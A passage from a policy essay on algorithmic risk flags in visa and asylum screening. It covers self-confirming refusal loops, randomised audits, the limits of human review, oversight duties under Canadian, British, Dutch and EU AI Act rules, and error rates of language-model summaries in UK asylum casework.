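To test a flag, the authority could remove it from a random share of flagged files before any officer sees them, and handle those files normally. Unlike the Dutch experiment with printed sheets, this test would measure the effects of both the label and the extra scrutiny. If officers refuse 33% of flagged applicants and would refuse 28% without the flag, the authority would need about 1,300 files with the flag and 1,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Dutch ministry gave its auditor data on 2.47 million applications from five years, so even if it flagged only 1% of them, it would have had about 25,000 flagged files to draw from. Applicants with a known overstay or forgery of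 their own could keep their flags.

The same draw could break a feedback loop without changing the cut-off for flags. In the earlier example, a country kept its flag as long as officers refused more than 25% of its applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply from such a country and the authority removes the flag from 100 of them at random. Officers will refuse about 10% of these, the usual rate for unflagged applicants. If the authority uses only those 100 files to decide whether to flag the country next year, the country will almost certainly lose its flag.

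In a blind second review, another officer decides the file without seeing the flag or the first decision. The authority has to mix refused and approved files so that the reviewer can't infer the first decision. If reviewers would approve 60 of 300 refused applicants, a fifth of those refusals depended on more than the file. To find out how much the flag contributes, the authority could show the flag to a random half of the reviewers. Canada already has officers review some automatic approvals blind, and adding files that officers refused would extend the check to refusals. This would require only staff time, but reviewers can share a colleague's mistaken belief, so their agreement doesn't show that a refusal was right.

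A visa authority can apply the idea behind COMPEX by giving intensive handling to a random sample of unflagged files. In the earlier example, two groups had equally many defective applications, but officers refused 10% of the unflagged group and 18% of the flagged one, only because intensive handling detected more of the defects. If the authority sampled 200 unflagged files, officers would refuse about 36 of them, or 18%, the same rate as in the flagged group, which would show that the flag wasn't identifying weaker applications. About 16 of the 36 would have received visas after ordinary handling, and everyone in the sample might wait longer for a decision. This experiment therefore makes screening stricter for the people in the sample, whereas a lottery gives some applicants a visa they would not otherwise have received.

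## What oversight would have to require

An authority is unlikely to run randomised tests of its own refusals unless somebody requires it to. Governments usually answer concerns about screening software by saying that an officer makes the final decision. The Home Office said this about the streaming tool, and the Canadian and Dutch governments say it about their systems. Officers do make the final decision on refusals in all three countries, but that doesn't mean they would catch a system's mistakes.

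### The argument that a human decides

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The officer's decision is independent of the risk flag.
2. The officer has the evidence to disagree when a flag is wrong.
3. The officer learns of mistakes and can correct them.
4. Wrong flags therefore don't lead to refusals that stay wrong.

The evidence on whether officers decide independently of the label is mixed. The Dutch experiment makes it unlikely that officers simply follow the label, but British officers once needed a manager's agreement to approve an application rated red. Even an impartial officer will find more defects in a file if a flag prompts her to look harder.

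Officers often have evidence that a flag doesn't fit a particular person, such as a record of earlier trips, but they rarely have evidence that a profile is wrong about a whole group, and Dutch officers can't even open the profiles. If an authority believes that 12% of a group would overstay and the true figure is 4%, an officer who reads 100 of the group's files will see bank statements but no overstays, whichever figure is right.

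The premise about learning is the weakest. Britain has about one officer for every 1,650 visit applications a year and refuses about 20% of them, so a typical officer refuses 330 people and admits 1,320. If 1% of those admitted claim asylum, she could learn of about 13 admissions that went wrong, but she would hear of almost none of her mistaken refusals, even if there were 250 of them. Feedback like this can only teach her to be stricter. Some refused applicants can ask for an administrative review, but according to EIN, inspectors found in 2025 that delays, staff shortages and operational weaknesses were undermining the reviews' ability to correct errors.

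The argument therefore fails for mistaken refusals, however conscientious the officers are. But there are other good reasons to have a person decide. *Better Together*, an article on fairness in EU law, identifies three claims made for human oversight: that it reduces bias and error, makes someone accountable, and brings empathy and attention to individual circumstances. Only the first depends on officers noticing mistakes, so a refused applicant still has reason to want an official who must justify the decision and can consider circumstances such as a dying parent.

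### Canadian and British duties

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal software that assists an officer's judgement as well as software that replaces it, so departments must follow it even when a person makes the final decision. They must complete an impact assessment, test data and models for unintended bias before launch, check that the data are accurate and relevant, and monitor results on a schedule. Systems at the second of four impact levels, such as visitor-visa triage, also need peer review.

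These duties could reveal a large difference in approval rates between nationalities, but not whether the refusals behind it were mistaken. A database can accurately record officers' refusals even if those refusals were wrong. The immigration department could also monitor triage for years by counting approvals, refusals and overrides without learning anything about the people it refused. A strict reading of the duty to use relevant data might rule out refusals as a label, because they reflect officers' decisions more than visitors' behaviour, but the Directive doesn't say so explicitly.

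British public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never trying to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Public bodies therefore have to make reasonable enquiries. An enquiry into the streaming tool would have found that refusals could put a nationality on the list, so the duty can expose a badly chosen label. It is much less likely to expose a mistaken belief about a group, because the Home Office can comply by considering a difference in refusal rates and giving reasons for it. For immigration functions, Parliament also removed the part of the duty that concerns advancing equality of opportunity between nationalities.

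British data protection law requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data and requires the data to be accurate. But, as in Canada, the record of a mistaken refusal can be accurate. The law has extra safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Under a 2025 reform, anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. This might help an applicant whose officer merely followed the system's colour rating, but probably not one whose officer read the file and agreed with the system's mistaken assessment.

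The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the most promising British instrument for revealing the labels a tool uses. Under it, government departments publish a record of each significant tool, including its data and how officials use its output. But EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reported in October 2026 that the Home Office was not listing two tools it uses in asylum cases. Outsiders could learn from a complete record that a tool counts refusals as evidence of risk, but not what the refused applicants would have done if admitted.

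### The Dutch register and the government's reply

The Dutch algorithm register likewise describes tools but not what later happened to the people they sorted. The Dutch data protection authority set out more demanding rules in 2024, when it advised that agencies can select files by risk without specific legislation if they meet five conditions. They must examine and address possible discrimination beforehand, test for it periodically, attach legal consequences only after meaningful human intervention, ensure that selection has no other significant effects, and tell people about the selection if a decision follows.

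Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, asked Dutch public agencies how far they met these conditions. They sent a questionnaire to 86 organisations, of which 42% answered most of it, and held group discussions with eleven. Many of the agencies saw no connection between selecting a file and judging it, because they believed staff treat a selected file like any other. The researchers didn't test whether staff do so in practice, and they couldn't establish whether the tools had a sound statistical basis.

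The government replied in June 2026 in Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter from the interior ministry to parliament about public agencies in general. It concluded that meaningful human intervention "always" takes place between selection and decision. That is a strong conclusion to draw from agencies' accounts of themselves, especially as the government warned in the same letter that the study was too limited to generalise from. It also acknowledged that agencies don't yet routinely test for bias and that their decisions don't mention risk selection.

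Regular bias tests could reveal a self-confirming refusal if they used the right benchmark. SigmaRed's audit compared risk profiles with past refusals, so it would have passed a system that reproduced officers' mistakes exactly. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute, Weerts (2026) warns that selective checks on a group can uncover more violations in it and so distort the picture of that group. Weerts adds that the findings largely apply to handmade rules too, and that no fairness statistic can replace a court's assessment of discrimination. The government is helping to develop a standard for testing profiling algorithms that fall outside the EU's AI Act. That standard could require agencies to keep outcomes separate from decisions.

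The condition that selection has no "other significant effects" could also matter. An authority can delete every flag and still keep the loop going if it stores the refusals that the flags caused and uses them to choose the next flags. The government is reassured by agencies' statements that they don't store or share risk selections, but those statements don't rule out this loop.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

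The AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, which include migration uses listed in Annex III. *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a European Commission guide from the AI Act Service Desk, gives the example of a system that ranks visa applicants by predicted overstay risk, using nationality and similar proxies, and puts specific groups on "intensive tracks". This is very close to the Dutch system. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, leaving the final decision to an officer does not change the classification.

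A tool still has to be an AI system, though. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Dutch officials set the 16% refusal threshold, but the software works out each month which groups exceed it. This could count as inference from data or as simple arithmetic that officials specified in full. The Commission's guide treats an ordinary rules engine combined with group statistics as high-risk, but its example assumes that AI produced the statistics. The Dutch foreign ministry's own search in 2025 found no high-risk AI systems.

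The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by that December date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives a deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI in the EU's large databases, which include the Visa Information System and ETIAS.

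### Data, oversight and performance under the Act

Article 10 is the existing rule that comes closest to requiring authorities to deal with missing outcomes. Developers of high-risk systems that use trained models must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. They must also look for biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. A developer who trained a model on refusals would have to write down what a refusal is supposed to measure. If the developer wrote that it measures the applicant's risk, a regulator could challenge that assumption.

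For systems that don't involve training a model, Article 10 applies only to testing data, which the Act defines as data for evaluating a system before its launch. If calculating a refusal rate doesn't count as training, Article 10 would not cover the Dutch ministry's five years of refusals or any of the monthly recalculations after launch. The 2026 amendment also lets authorities use sensitive personal data to look for bias in more situations, particularly where outputs influence future inputs, but states that this "does not create any obligation" to look.

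The duty of human oversight in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* largely repeats the argument that a human decides. Overseers must be able to understand a system, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that this is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and argues that the causes of this bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between developers and users. Article 14 doesn't require overseers to learn how refused cases would have turned out.

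*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that officers are allowed to reject a flag, but finding out whether they reject the mistaken ones takes an experiment. In visa screening, even an experiment would need outcomes for flagged applicants to establish which flags were wrong.

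Developers must also monitor a system's performance after launch. The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, which the developer states. If the purpose is to predict which applications officers will refuse, a self-confirming flag will appear to perform very well.

### Whether the feedback-loop duty covers recalculated rules

Article 15(4) is the only provision that names feedback loops as something to prevent. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after launch must be built to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether the duty covers a system like the Dutch one, whose thresholds stay fixed while new data change the list of flagged groups every month.

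The argument against saying the software learns is that its method doesn't change. The same refusal rate always gives the same result, just as a thermostat responds to a colder room without learning. The ministry has told parliament that its system is not self-learning, though it was not discussing the Act.

The duty addresses the danger that what happened to earlier applicants will change how the system treats later ones, which supports a broader reading of "learn". A model that updates itself every month and a table that software recalculates every month can flag the same groups for the same reason. It would be odd if a developer could escape the duty by choosing the simpler method. The broader reading fits the purpose of the provision better, but the ministry's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "learn", and a court could adopt either.

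A broader sentence in the same paragraph may help. It requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise in their environment, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons". Such an error arguably occurs when a flag leads officers to refuse more people and those refusals then renew the flag. But Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act doesn't define robustness or explain what consistent performance over a system's lifecycle means. Regulators would therefore have a lot of room to decide how much to demand.

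Even if the duty applies, it is easier to use against a loop in which flags cause refusals and refusals renew flags, because an output clearly influences an input. An authority that refuses everyone in a group also influences the data, but it does so by preventing new evidence from appearing. An engineer checking the data for distorted entries could miss this because there are no entries to check.

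### Six requirements

None of these regimes clearly obliges an authority to find out whether it is refusing the wrong people. The following requirements would come much closer:

1. Declare the label. The authority should publish which recorded facts count as evidence of risk and how much each one counts. The Home Office never disclosed the streaming tool's weights. This answers the failure in which officials mistake a proxy label for conduct.
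2. Never count a refusal as an outcome. This breaks the loop in which refusals renew the flag that caused them. A proven forgery can still count, but as a forgery, and as a share of the documents that staff checked.
3. Report outcomes apart from refusals. Suppose 400 people from one group apply, officers refuse 380, and one of the 20 admitted overstays. A combined label gives an adverse rate of 95%. Separate figures show that the evidence on conduct comes from 20 people and fits a true overstay rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. This exposes groups about which the authority has stopped learning.
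4. Keep a randomised comparison. Removing the flag from some files at random would show how many refusals it causes, and admitting some people at random would supply missing outcomes.
5. Let risk flags expire unless new evidence renews them. Refusals made under the flag must not count as new evidence. The Dutch profiles already last only a month, but refusals from the past five years can renew them. This requirement answers the failure in which an old mistake or a temporary crackdown becomes permanent.
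6. Publish audits with their statistical power, meaning the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. This prevents "we found no effect" from turning into "there is no effect", as it did with the Dutch experiment.

Disclosing what label a screening system is trained to predict, and reporting outcomes separately from refusals, would take little work because authorities already hold most of the data. These steps would also make it possible to identify which groups most need a randomised test.

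### Costs and objections

Letting a flag lapse does harm if the flag was right. Suppose 500 people a year apply from a flagged group, and officers refuse 40% of them with the flag and 10% without it. If the flag lapses for a year, officers will admit another 150 people. If 20% of these overstay, the country gets 30 more overstays and 120 more visitors who go home on time. An authority could limit the harm by letting the flag lapse for only a random part of the group.

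Some officials will object that ignoring refusals throws away unrecorded knowledge, like that of the officers in world A. The authority could have officers record what they notice, then check whether admitted applicants with the same observation on file overstayed more often than other admitted applicants. This would test some of the officers' impressions, though not all.

The need to keep risk profiles secret is a more serious concern. If the Home Office published its 200 profiles, dishonest applicants could change their stated occupation or travel plans to avoid a match. But it wouldn't help them to know that the Home Office counts asylum claims and leaves out refusals. Authorities can publish the labels and overall results, and show the profiles to independent inspectors in confidence. The AI Act similarly puts migration systems in a non-public section of the EU's register. However, this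 secrecy prevents applicants and their lawyers from challenging the profiles.

Small numbers limit what any audit can find. If an authority flags 2,000 applications a year and removes the flag from 200 at random, it would need about three and a half years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting that the flag raises refusals from 28% to 33%. An audit of a single nationality with 50 applicants a year would never produce a useful result on its own. The authority can combine small groups and test the flagging rule as a whole, although the average may hide a mistake about one group. Having so little data also weakens the case for profiling a small group.

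Better measurement also requires more surveillance. To report outcomes, an authority has to link visa files to entry and exit records and keep them for years. If it publishes that one of 20 visitors from a small town overstayed, the neighbours may work out who it was. The authority could reduce this risk by giving exact figures only to auditors and publishing broader totals. Tests for ethnic bias may require even more sensitive data, and the Dutch government is still examining when agencies may use such data for these tests.

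### Suspending, measuring or keeping the tools

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend its two asylum tools until they have been independently evaluated. Chiusi goes beyond individual tools and recommends strict regulation of high-risk systems before anyone uses them, stronger freedom-of-information laws and a narrower definition of national security. The best argument for suspending visa triage as well is that critics should not have to prove harm first. A refused applicant can't show that she would have gone home, so a tool that stops only once harm is proven may never stop. Suspension would also end any loop that depends on the tool's flag. But officers would go on refusing people, and stopping the software would not reveal whether any of those refused would have gone home.

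The Dutch government prefers to keep risk selection and improve the safeguards. In its letter, it calls the tools essential for agencies that handle very large numbers of files. This position makes sense if measurement follows, since a well-run system can collect evidence that scattered officers never would. But the government proposes a "phased" approach, saying that agencies need time, and sets no date after which an untested tool must stop, so a tool could run for years without being tested. A compromise would be to give each tool a deadline and suspend it automatically if the authority hadn't published the required results by then.

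A third group would keep the tools because officers without software have the same blind spot. They are right that refusing people creates the blind spot, with or without software. Human decisions can also be poor. *Regular procedure*, an account of the British asylum system, reports that only 52% of asylum decisions met the Home Office's own quality standards in 2024. The National Audit Office later found significant or more serious errors in 42% of a sample. These figures measure the quality of officials' work on asylum cases, not how many visa refusals were mistaken, but they are a good reason not to treat unaided judgement as a safe default.

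However, ten officers who make independent mistakes are better than one shared rule. In the example of 1,000 groups, suppose ten officers each judged a safe group on 25 admissions of their own. Each would still have a 7.6% chance of deciding to refuse the group from then on, so applicants would be no less likely to be refused at first. But the chance that all ten would do so is less than one in 100 billion. The others would keep admitting people, and their records could correct the mistake. This advantage shrinks if the officers follow common guidance or share a prejudice. An authority that replaces varied judgement with a common rule should therefore deliberately collect evidence in some other way.

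### Child-welfare hotlines

The same questions arise wherever officials sort cases and see the results of only some of them. The child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, whose records De-Arteaga and colleagues used, introduced a screening tool in 2016. The tool scores calls from 1 to 20 based on the predicted chance that the child will enter care within two years. Whether a child enters care is partly an official decision, so this label has some of the same weakness as a visa refusal.

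The county also provides some of the best evidence in favour of human judgement. In 2020 De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and could see that the score didn't fit it. This supports the premises about independence and evidence in that setting. It doesn't show that staff would notice a misleading label, since the fault affected particular scores and not what the tool was built to predict.

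Missing outcomes are less of a problem here. If staff wrongly decide not to investigate, the child still lives nearby, and a hospital visit or another call may reveal the mistake. The missing evidence is also mainly about families that staff believe to be safe, just as the missing evidence at the Greek border was mainly about travellers believed to be safe. The county could therefore learn by investigating a random sample of low-scoring calls. This would intrude on innocent families, but it wouldn't require anyone to ignore a child who seemed to be in danger. The requirements to declare the label, separate decisions from outcomes and report statistical power apply almost unchanged, but the case for a random comparison depends on which mistakes stay hidden and who bears the burden of finding them.

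### Language models in asylum cases

The two British asylum tools are language models, which generate new text instead of assigning a score. Alsherif and Deen (2026) explain in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for parliament, that both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, one to summarise interview transcripts and the other to answer caseworkers' questions about policy on particular countries. The Home Office introduced the policy tool fully in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group.

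EIN reported that in the Home Office's pilot, the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case and the policy tool 37 minutes, with no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. But 9% of the pilot summaries were so inaccurate or incomplete that staff removed them from the trial. After the wider launch, Home Office experts checked 203 summaries, and 22% failed the first assessment. If the sample was random, the true failure rate was probably between 17% and 28%. The Home Office hasn't made its procedure clear, so the reviewers may have applied a stricter standard than the one used in the pilot. They checked only about 0.3% of the estimated 70,000 cases in that period, and the policy tool has no similar regular checks.

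Unlike a mistaken visa refusal, a bad summary can be detected by comparing it with the transcript, so the Home Office could measure this error rate precisely by checking more cases. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and the same check would show whether they do. It is much harder to find out what happens to a person after a mistaken asylum refusal, because the danger may arise abroad after she has been sent back.

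Summaries also weaken the assumption that officers have the evidence to disagree. A caseworker who reads only the summary can't notice that it omits a detail, such as the date of an arrest that explains an apparent contradiction. If the Home Office later trained a model on the summaries, the training data would lack that detail too, even though the applicant had mentioned it. According to EIN, a legal opinion published by Open Rights Group in March 2026 concluded that aspects of the tools' use are likely to be unlawful, particularly where applicants don't know about the tools.

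Software that writes neutral summaries can be exempt from the EU's high-risk duties, but not if it assesses credibility or connects an applicant's statements to the law. A model that ranked cases by risk would raise the same questions as the Dutch profiles. If developers trained it on old decisions, or gave it past refusal letters as examples, it could learn officers' reasons for refusing people without evidence that those reasons were right.

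The United States plans to automate more of its immigration work. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that a first AI platform would start within 30 days, according to IANS's *US plans AI push for visa processing* (2026). The platform would begin with the backlog of applications from people who came to the country as children. Mullin also said the department was re-examining many people whom the previous administration had approved. Because such a review covers only people who were approved, it can find mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals.
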